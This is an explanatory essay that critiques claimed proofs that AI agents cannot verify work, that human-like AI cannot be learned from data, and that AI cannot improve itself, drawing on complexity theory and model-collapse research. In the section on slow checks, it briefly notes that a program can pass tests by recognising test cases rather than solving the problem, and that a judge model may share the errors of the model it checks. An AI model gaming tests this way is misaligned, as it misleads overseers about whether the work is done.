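If agents make mistakes, a company might use a second agent to check the first. Sikka and Sikka argue that this will not work in general because verifying a task is often harder than doing it. Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They write that, without precomputed bounds, heuristics or other approximations, verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing it with every other route. There are 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

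In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp, and independently Richard Bellman, published a method that finds an exact answer with far less work and none of those aids. Suppose a route starts in city 1, has passed through cities 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and is now in city 5. The best way to complete the trip doesn't depend on the order of the earlier cities, so the method keeps only the shortest of these partial routes. It stores one distance for each combination of visited cities and current city. For 20 cities, the method takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 4 × 10⁸, which a laptop can do in seconds.

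The number of steps still grows exponentially, so the method would take far too long for 100 cities. Other methods can prove, without listing the alternatives, that no shorter route exists, and in 2006 researchers used them to solve a problem with 85,900 locations. Nobody has proved that the travelling salesperson problem requires exponential time, and such a proof would settle whether P equals NP.

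Verifying a shortest route can't be much harder than finding one, because anyone who can find one can compare its length with that of the proposed route. A company often needs to know only whether a route is shorter than 500 kilometres, and checking that takes 20 additions. As hwayne points out, a problem can take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to verify, and most computer scientists believe this is true of the hardest problems in NP.

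For matrix multiplication, there is a direct counterexample to the claim that checking a cubic task takes cubic time. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that one can check whether AB = C without multiplying A by B:

1. Pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r* and compare the two answers.

If C is wrong, the answers differ with probability at least one half. Checking with twenty random lists misses an error less than one time in a million. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the twenty checks take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the schoolbook method.

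Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation* that verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding one. An AI system that is right 90% of the time could therefore be very valuable to someone who can identify the other 10%. He also suggests easier, partial checks, such as whether a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. These catch some errors but can't show that a result is correct.

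Verifying some systems, such as large neural networks, takes a lot of computation. Sikka and Sikka mention software with so many possible states that no one can check them all. This is a good reason to be cautious about agents that write important software. But the difficulty comes from the size of the program, so it affects human reviewers and conventional tools as well.

### Token budgets

Sikka and Sikka consider whether reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, escape their theorem. They doubt it for two reasons, though they say they have not yet analysed the question rigorously. One reason is that each token still involves the same limited operation, and a single step of the task may need more than that. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction overcomes this objection for every problem in P by dividing the work into steps small enough for that operation.

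Their other argument, which is much better, is that many tasks require far more tokens than a model may write. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, so a model that used ten tokens to write down each one would need ten billion tokens. They also cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves, which at ten tokens per move is more than ten million tokens. Each move is easy to find, and a program of a few lines can print the whole list, but the list is too long for a model to write out itself.

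Theorems can also show how long a chain of thought must be. Producing *t* tokens takes roughly *t*² steps of ordinary computation when *t* is larger than the input. A problem that requires *n*⁶ steps on an input of length *n* therefore needs at least about *n*³ tokens. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can win at chess on boards of any size takes exponential time. Any transformer that solved this problem for all board sizes would need exponentially many tokens. The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which here does establish a limit on LLMs, though the limit applies equally to every other computer.

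Some bounds are specific to transformers. Alireza Amiri, Xinting Huang, Mark Rofin and Michael Hahn proved in 2025 that if each of a transformer's attention units can attend to only one position at a time, the transformer needs a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the input's length to compute parity. Real attention units average over many positions, so the bound doesn't cover them. Chiang and Cholak's transformer uses such averages to compute parity with no chain of thought.

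### Agents with tools

The theorem is stated for LLM-based agents as well as LLMs, but its proof assumes that an agent can do only what its LLM does while producing tokens. Most agents can also run programs. An agent asked to multiply two large matrices stored in a file can write one line of code, and the computer will do a billion multiplications in about a second.

According to Landymore, Vishal Sikka told WIRED that a "pure LLM" has this limitation but that people can build components around LLMs to overcome it. Web Directions quotes a similar concession, that several LLMs working together can achieve more than one. Both statements are sensible, but they contradict the theorem's claim about agents. Web Directions concludes that the theorem is true of a model without tools and irrelevant to one with them. The first conclusion is too generous to the theorem, which fails even for a model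 that writes a long answer without tools, and in many cases for one that writes a single token.

How well agents perform has to be measured. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

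The exact figures are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the results for recent AI models by up to 20%, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its tests include too few tasks of that length. The results still contradict the headline that agents are incapable of functional work, but they don't refute Vishal Sikka's remark about reliability, because a success rate of one half is far too low for many jobs.

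METR measures the length of a task by the hours a person would need, so its results don't test a theorem about running time either. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would take more than 300 years to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by hand, but the task is easy for an agent that can run code.

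## Intractability and the claim that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Sikka and Sikka argued that a trained model has too little time to work out its answers. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a running-time argument about training instead. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that nobody can create human-level AI by learning from data, because finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time. Their theorem is about learning from any source of data, and they did not prove that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

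### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who wants to build a human-like AI system from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and both are strings of bits. Her computer has room for a program of at most K bits. Her task is:

*Find a program A of at most K bits that, in a randomly drawn situation s, behaves as a person might with a probability of at least |B_s|/|B| + ε.*

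B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours, a random choice is human-like 25% of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin of ε, which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ, where *n* is the number of bits in a situation and *d* is a fixed number. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the margin is 0.0001, so a program that is human-like 25.01% of the time passes. The learning method may fail almost every time, as long as its chance of success also doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer.

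Dr. Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and that the program can be fast, so any difficulty comes from finding it.

The assumptions about Dr. Ingenia are generous because they are meant to give a lower bound on the difficulty. Real engineers use text scraped from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what situation. If the task is hopeless for Dr. Ingenia, it should be hopeless for these engineers too. This reasoning is valid if her task is no harder than theirs in any other respect.

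### What NP-hard means

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Satisfiability is one of them, because a program can easily check whether a given assignment of true and false to the variables meets every condition on a list. Finding such an assignment may be much harder, since 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues call a problem intractable if no polynomial-time method solves it. NP-hard problems are intractable only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. Since Dr. Ingenia's method may make random choices, the theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that randomness doesn't make NP-hard problems easy. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions,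 so they are not the argument's weakness.

### The reduction

The proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a fast method for one problem would solve another problem that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples of *n*-bit inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a number *k*. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

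- some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly
- no program of at most *k* bits, however slow, predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss

The task is to determine which of the two cases holds. The cases are very different, but trying every program to tell them apart is infeasible, since there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits. The problem's hardness follows from a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022.

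Now suppose that some method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem in polynomial time. One could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to *k*, and let M learn from the examples.
2. Test the program that M produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

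If a perfect program exists, M has some chance of finding a program that does better than a coin flip, and running M enough times makes success almost certain. If no good program of at most *k* bits exists, M can't produce one. Suppose M succeeds one time in 100 and its successful programs are right 55% of the time. With 500 runs, 10,000 test examples for each program and a pass mark of 52.5%, the final answer is wrong less than 1% of the time.

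So M would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. If no such method exists, neither does M.

### "No conceivable method"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language or perception. They call today's systems "decoys" and object to cognitive scientists who treat them as models of human thought. ScienceBlog quotes the team as saying that, even with every advantage, "there is no conceivable method of achieving what big tech companies promise". Van Rooij illustrates why cognition is hard to replicate with conversation, where a good reply may depend on something a person heard fifteen minutes or half a lifetime ago.

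They expect readers to object that existing AI systems already seem human-like. They answer that the resemblance disappears under rigorous testing, and that AI researchers tend to treat any improvement on a benchmark as evidence of good general performance. However much AI improves, they write, it will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". Their criticism of benchmarks is often justified. But if each situation is described by 100 bits, a system that is human-like in 99% of situations is still wrong in about 10²⁸ of them, so a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right in nearly all of them.

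Another objection is that engineers could learn the parts of a mind separately and then combine them. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that if both steps were tractable, learning the whole mind would be tractable too, which contradicts the theorem. This reply holds only if the theorem applies to human minds.

Their argument is stronger against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed should have a tractable procedure that provably finds the target, and nobody has one for human-level AI. But searches often succeed without a guarantee, so the lack of one doesn't show that this search will fail.

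### Human data and arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) locates the error in the reduction. M is supposed to be a method for learning human behaviour, but in step 1 it receives the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not have anything to do with people. A method could work well on human data and fail on the Perfect-vs-Chance data. The procedure would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

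The gap is easy to miss because the paper uses the same letter, D, for the source of human behaviour and for the arbitrary source in Perfect-vs-Chance. According to Guerzhoy, the appendix assumes that M learns "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that assumption, but Dr. Ingenia's problem is then to learn any pattern a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy points out that researchers have long known that some of these patterns are unlearnable, citing a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant.

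Van Rooij has a partial answer, which Guerzhoy attributes both to the paper and to a post of hers on social media. The proof covers only data sources from which a program can generate examples in polynomial time. This excludes sources that no realistic process could produce, and if human cognition is a fast computation, human behaviour meets the condition. But many other sources meet it too. A program can quickly generate strings of nonsense that no person would utter, or label each input with one bit of its cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be unpredictable. Showing that human behaviour belongs to a class with some hard-to-learn members therefore doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

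The same gap undermines the lower bound. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data, which makes her task easier, but the proof also requires her method to work for every source of data that a fast program can generate, which no real engineer needs. Her failure therefore doesn't show that a real engineer would fail. Similarly, if a translator with unlimited time can't translate from every possible language, she may still be able to translate from French.

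In a talk summarised in the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij made the more careful claim that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a type of network, so this claim leaves open whether a well-chosen type would make the problem tractable.

### The same proof for photographs

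Guerzhoy also argues that the same reasoning would prove something false. If one replaces "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "ImageNet labels", the labels in a large collection of photographs, the mathematics stays the same, because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet a convolutional network learned to do it well in 2012. Its five guesses among 1,000 categories included the right one about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

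A defender could reply that ImageNet is a problem of fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns situations of growing length. Guerzhoy avoids this reply with a simpler example, in which the task is to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for images of any size, but the proof would apply to it just as well.

### How low the bar is

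Guerzhoy also objects that van Rooij and colleagues never define "human-like" mathematically. They describe the source of the data in words, as what people do in various situations, and one can't prove that a hard problem reduces to something without a mathematical definition.

The one part of "human-like" that they do define, the margin over chance, is also a problem, because a trivial program can meet it. Suppose the behaviours are written replies of 100 characters, with eight bits per character. A random string of 800 bits has less than one chance in 10⁹⁷ of containing only lower-case letters and spaces, and is even less likely to be a sensible reply, so chance level is practically zero. Now take a tiny program, found without any training, that always replies "I don't know", followed by blanks. If a person might say this in one situation out of 100, the program is human-like 1% of the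 time and easily passes the test.

Dr. Ingenia's problem is therefore trivial for at least one realistic description of human conversation. The theorem still holds, because the labels in the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance prevent any simple trick from doing better than chance. But van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems must fail to meet even this low standard, which can't be right for written replies. A higher standard would make the problem harder and more interesting, but we would still have no proof that it is intractable for human data.

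### Satisfiability in practice

Guerzhoy compares the argument to claiming that a particular satisfiability problem must be hard because satisfiability is NP-hard. Some of these problems are easy, such as those in which no condition on the list has more than two parts. The condition "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true. A program can follow chains of such consequences from each variable. The conditions are contradictory only if, for some variable, assuming it is true forces it to be false and assuming it is false forces it to be true. The program can check this in a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

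Many problems without such a convenient form are also easy in practice. Chip designers look for errors in circuits by using satisfiability solvers on problems that can have millions of variables. In 2022 Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services reported that the company was calling solvers that extend these methods a billion times a day to check rules about who may access customers' data.

Solvers have also settled questions in mathematics. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to find out whether each whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and the solver ruled them all out in about two days on 800 processor cores.

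Small problems can nevertheless be very hard. The conditions for fitting 21 pigeons into 20 holes, with no more than one pigeon in each, involve only 420 variables, but a standard solver can fail on them. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the style of reasoning behind most solvers needs exponentially many steps as the number of pigeons grows. A person can tell by counting that the conditions are contradictory, and a solver with a method for counting can detect this too. How hard a problem is in practice depends on its structure and on whether the method can exploit it.

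Guerzhoy sees learning the same way. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have regularities at every scale. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a successful learning method needs an inductive bias that suits the source of its data, as the bias of convolutional networks suits images. He concedes that engineers may never find a good bias for human behaviour as a whole, and claims only that nobody has proved they won't, not that human behaviour is learnable.

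### Restricting the data

One way to repair the proof would be to find hard problems within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, including those that encrypt messages, so some examples of human behaviour consist of an algorithm's input and output. Learning the connection between them might be intractable.

Guerzhoy doubts that this works. People have limited working memory, so they usually do long calculations with pencil and paper. If the data include what they write down, learning may be much easier, as it is for parity when training includes the intermediate steps. Removing those steps may make the problem hard, but also artificial. In the extreme case, the data would contain encrypted messages but not the secret random key used to encrypt them. Neither a learning algorithm nor another person could predict such messages, but hardly anyone would call that a failure to be human-like.

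It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms or only known ones and slight variations on them. If the training data contain a program for each known algorithm, a learner can use that program instead of working out the algorithm from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy concludes that anyone who repairs the proof in this way must show that the unlearnable part of the data is interesting in its own right. That part would also have to be large, because Dr. Ingenia's standard is an average over all situations. A system that fails completely at encryption could still meet the standard by doing well at everything else.

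### What a valid proof would have to show

A valid proof needs a mathematical description of human behaviour that is broad enough to include real people and narrow enough to exclude nonsense and secret codes. Guerzhoy considers the suggestion that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, which would make a detailed description unnecessary. He says a proof of this would be highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't give one.

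The description also has to cover a whole family of possible data sources. If some program imitates a single source well, then a fast method exists that ignores the data and prints that program, even if nobody knows which method it is. Complexity-theoretic hardness can therefore only be a property of a family. The proof would have to show that most members of the family are hard to learn, or at least that the one describing actual people is. Otherwise human behaviour might be an easy case in a hard family, just as satisfiability is hard in general but easy when each condition has only two parts.

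Hirahara's theorem concerns programs that are close to the smallest possible size. Nobody has proved that learning is still NP-hard if the program may be far larger than necessary, although cryptographic assumptions imply that some sources remain unlearnable even then. Van Rooij and colleagues say that an engineer who buys more memory faces the same problem with a larger K. But human behaviour doesn't become more complicated when she buys memory, so she may end up with far more than the smallest human-like program needs. A practical conclusion about the next few decades would also require an estimate of how much computation learning would take for situations of realistic length, which NP-hardness alone does not provide.

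Finally, the proof would have to account for children, who learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation, so on their assumptions a child's brain carries out some learning method that works on human data. Children do have advantages over Dr. Ingenia. They learn by acting as well as by watching, and they start with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Those advantages may be very hard to reproduce in a machine, but proving that this is intractable would require studying brains and evolution, and the theorem covers only learning from arbitrary data.

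## Model collapse and the claim that AI cannot improve itself

If companies train each model on text that earlier models wrote, errors may build up and rare knowledge may disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, examines what this implies for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. An earlier version of the preprint, titled *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, prompted a blog post claiming that such improvement is "mathematically impossible". Model collapse does happen under certain conditions, but developers can avoid those conditions, and the earlier version stated them wrongly.

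### A bell curve that copies itself

The simplest case needs only a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights, and no neural network. Draw 100 random samples from it, calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and use these two numbers to define a new bell curve. Then draw 100 samples from the new curve and repeat the process.

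Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each new variance is on average 99% of the previous one. After 500 rounds the expected variance is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7% of the original. A typical run ends far lower, at about 0.004%, because a few high-variance runs pull up the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias, but a typical run still ends at about 0.6% because random errors accumulate from round to round and nothing corrects them.

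If ten of the 100 samples in each round come from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original, however many rounds follow. When the expected variance is a share *v* of the original, the share after the next round is at least 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9*v*), and this lower bound settles at about 91%. The actual figure is higher because the curve's mean also drifts a little, which spreads out the combined samples.

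The speed of the collapse depends on the sample size. With a billion samples per round and no fresh data, 500 rounds would reduce the expected variance by only about 0.00005%. Rare items are more vulnerable, since if a model only copies frequencies, a phrase missing from one round's sample cannot come back.

### Zenil's theorem and its correction

Zenil treats recursive training as a sequence of probability distributions Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, one for each generation of the model. P is the distribution of real data, and αₜ is the share of real data at step *t*:

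Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

The training objective is the usual one for language models, which rewards a high probability for each text in the training data. If a successor R trains on samples from its predecessor Q, its expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which does not depend on R. D(Q‖R) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far R is from Q. It is zero only if the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q. With unlimited samples and perfect training, a model that learns only from its own output neither improves nor collapses.

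Collapse arises from finite samples. Zenil measures diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, this chance falls on average by 1/N of its value per generation. With a fixed N and no fresh data, the model eventually produces the same output every time. This calculation describes a model that only counts how often each output appears, and Zenil does not claim that it describes neural networks in general.

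The earlier version, as Web Directions summarises it, assumed that the share of fresh data falls towards zero and concluded that the system must then converge to a degraded end state. The later version corrects this. The initial error disappears only if the shares add up to an unlimited total. This happens if the shares in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, in which case only 1% of the initial error remains after 99 rounds and the rest keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their total is limited, and half of the initial error remains forever.

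These figures ignore sampling errors. In Zenil's model, those errors stay under control if the *number* of fresh examples per round also grows without limit. The number can grow even while fresh examples make up a shrinking share of the data, as might happen on an internet where people keep writing but machines write faster.

The blog post left out the paper's stated limits. Even the earlier version said that its results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse", and it excluded systems with a steady supply of fresh data or a fixed external test. Web Directions rightly objects to the omission, but it also says the mathematics is fine, when the theorem itself contained an error.

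Other retellings vary in how much of the original they keep. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) calls self-training "a fool's errand". A 2026 blog post on a York University website, *without human intelligence model collapse*, keeps the essential condition that the model has no "independent grounding, evaluation, and selection".

Zenil's subtitle, *The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis*, also goes beyond his mathematics, which contains no estimate of when anything will happen. By "symbolic model synthesis" he means building and testing explicit hypotheses, such as programs or equations. He includes any neural network that does this, whatever its design. An LLM that writes a program, runs it and revises it after a failure already does some of this.

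### Replacing real data or adding to it

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiments on model collapse in *Nature*. They trained a small language model from Meta, with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

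Most of the alarming results came from replacing the real data entirely with synthetic data. Companies have little reason to do this, since they can keep their old data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues mathematically compared replacing the data in each round of training with adding synthetic data to everything collected before. For linear regression models, they found that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulates.

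Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with bell curves and language models. Adding data kept the models stable even as the share of real data approached zero, which fits Zenil's correction. When the pool of data grew but each model trained on only a fixed amount of it, performance declined slowly from one generation to the next. This slow decline is a more realistic worry than sudden collapse because computing power is limited.

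Synthetic data can also help. Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave clearly worse results in many subjects. These experiments cover a single round of synthetic data, so they do not show what would happen after repeated rounds.

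In Zenil's own experiment, small learning systems had to infer hidden programs from the bit sequences those programs produced. After 14 rounds of learning from its own predictions, one system predicted new bits correctly 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A second system, which could check randomly chosen predictions against the hidden program's real output, reached 99%. A third, which selected the predictions to check, reached 100%. All three agreed perfectly with the data they had accepted, so the first system's consistency was not evidence that its predictions were right. The systems were tiny, but the comparison isolates the effect of an outside check.

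### The data processing inequality

Some people offer a more general proof that self-improvement is impossible, based on a standard theorem of information theory. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y. The data processing inequality then states:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A photocopy of a photograph, for example, cannot reveal more about the scene than the photograph does. In the argument, X is the world, Y is the training data and Z is the model's output. The conclusion is that a successor trained on Z cannot contain more information about the world than Y did, so it cannot be better than its predecessor.

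The first half of the conclusion is correct. A model whose data stop in 2020 cannot infer who won an election in 2024, however much computation it uses. But the inequality does not imply collapse, because a perfect copy loses no information. It also applies only to a closed chain, and if the model runs an experiment or a user corrects a mistake, information about the world enters from outside Y.

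The second half fails because the inequality doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract information. Suppose that X is a pair of secret 300-digit prime numbers and Y is their product. Y determines X, so in this sense it already contains all the information, but nobody knows a practical way to factorise such a number. A program that could do so would satisfy the inequality and still reveal something that nobody else could work out.

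Proof checkers, game results and software tests are useful for the same reason. The rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid, and the rules of chess and the moves played determine who won a game. A model that has the rules already has this information in the theorem's sense, but it still has to compute the answer. A bound on information about the world does not limit how much the model can improve at proofs or chess.

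Zenil accepts the inequality but uses an example to show how little it implies about learners with finite resources. Suppose one of 1,024 boxes contains a ball. The full set of boxes holds 10 bits of information about where the ball is, but someone who has time to open only half of them learns 5.5 bits on average. Opening more boxes increases what the person knows, although the boxes contain no more information. In the later version, Zenil also corrects the idea that methods favouring short programs escape the inequality. These methods may find an answer sooner, but the same bound applies to them.

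*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Unlike mutual information, epiplexity can increase when a computer only processes data it already has.

### Learning from games and tests

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without any human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win. After 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155 and losing six.

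In Zenil's notation, AlphaZero's share of real data was zero throughout, but it did not collapse. AlphaZero does not meet the theorem's hypotheses, because it was not trained to reproduce its previous play. Its search added computation, and the rules of the game determined which side had won.

Language models can learn in a similar way from verifiable rewards. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or running tests on code. Training then makes the solutions that pass more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method raised one model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human-written solutions to imitate.

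Filtering a model's answers before training on them can improve its successor even if the training objective stays the same. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20% of its attempts. If the training data includes all its answers, the successor that best fits the data is also right 20% of the time. If a program first discards the wrong answers, the successor that best fits the remaining data is always right on that question.

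But a filter only helps if the model produces some correct answers. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared several models before and after training on verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many when each had many attempts. The training seems to have made solutions the original models could already produce more likely, rather than adding new ones. That result applies to the methods they tested, and AlphaZero shows that it is not a general limit on learning from verifiable rewards.

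Getting better at chess does not make a program better at designing chess programs. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, had in mind machines that get better at designing machines. One modest example is AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Google DeepMind's Gemini models to write and test programs. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one part of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The developers could tell that the change was an improvement because running time is easy to measure.

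### Where checks are slow or unreliable

Many fields have no test as quick as running a program. A drug trial can take years, and historians may never settle why a government fell. Even in AI research, a promising idea may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works. A self-improving system can generate proposals far faster than anyone can test them, and Zenil expects validation to become the bottleneck.

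Using one model to judge another is a shortcut, but the judge may share the first model's mistakes. Zenil compared how 26 versions of existing language models predicted simple number sequences. The part of their predictions that his reference models could not explain was more similar within model families (a correlation of 0.47) than between them (0.29). He calls this finding exploratory because he chose the test after an earlier one had found no family effect. Tests can also mislead, because a program might pass every one its developers wrote by recognising the test cases, without solving the general problem.

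This is the strongest part of the sceptics' case, and it does not depend on a theorem. It also applies to human researchers, who cannot shorten a ten-year trial by thinking harder.

Most available measurements of AI's part in AI research come from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic produced the ratings with its own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

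An independent study found a similar division of labour. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Neither this study nor the companies' figures measure whether each generation of AI makes the next one easier to build.
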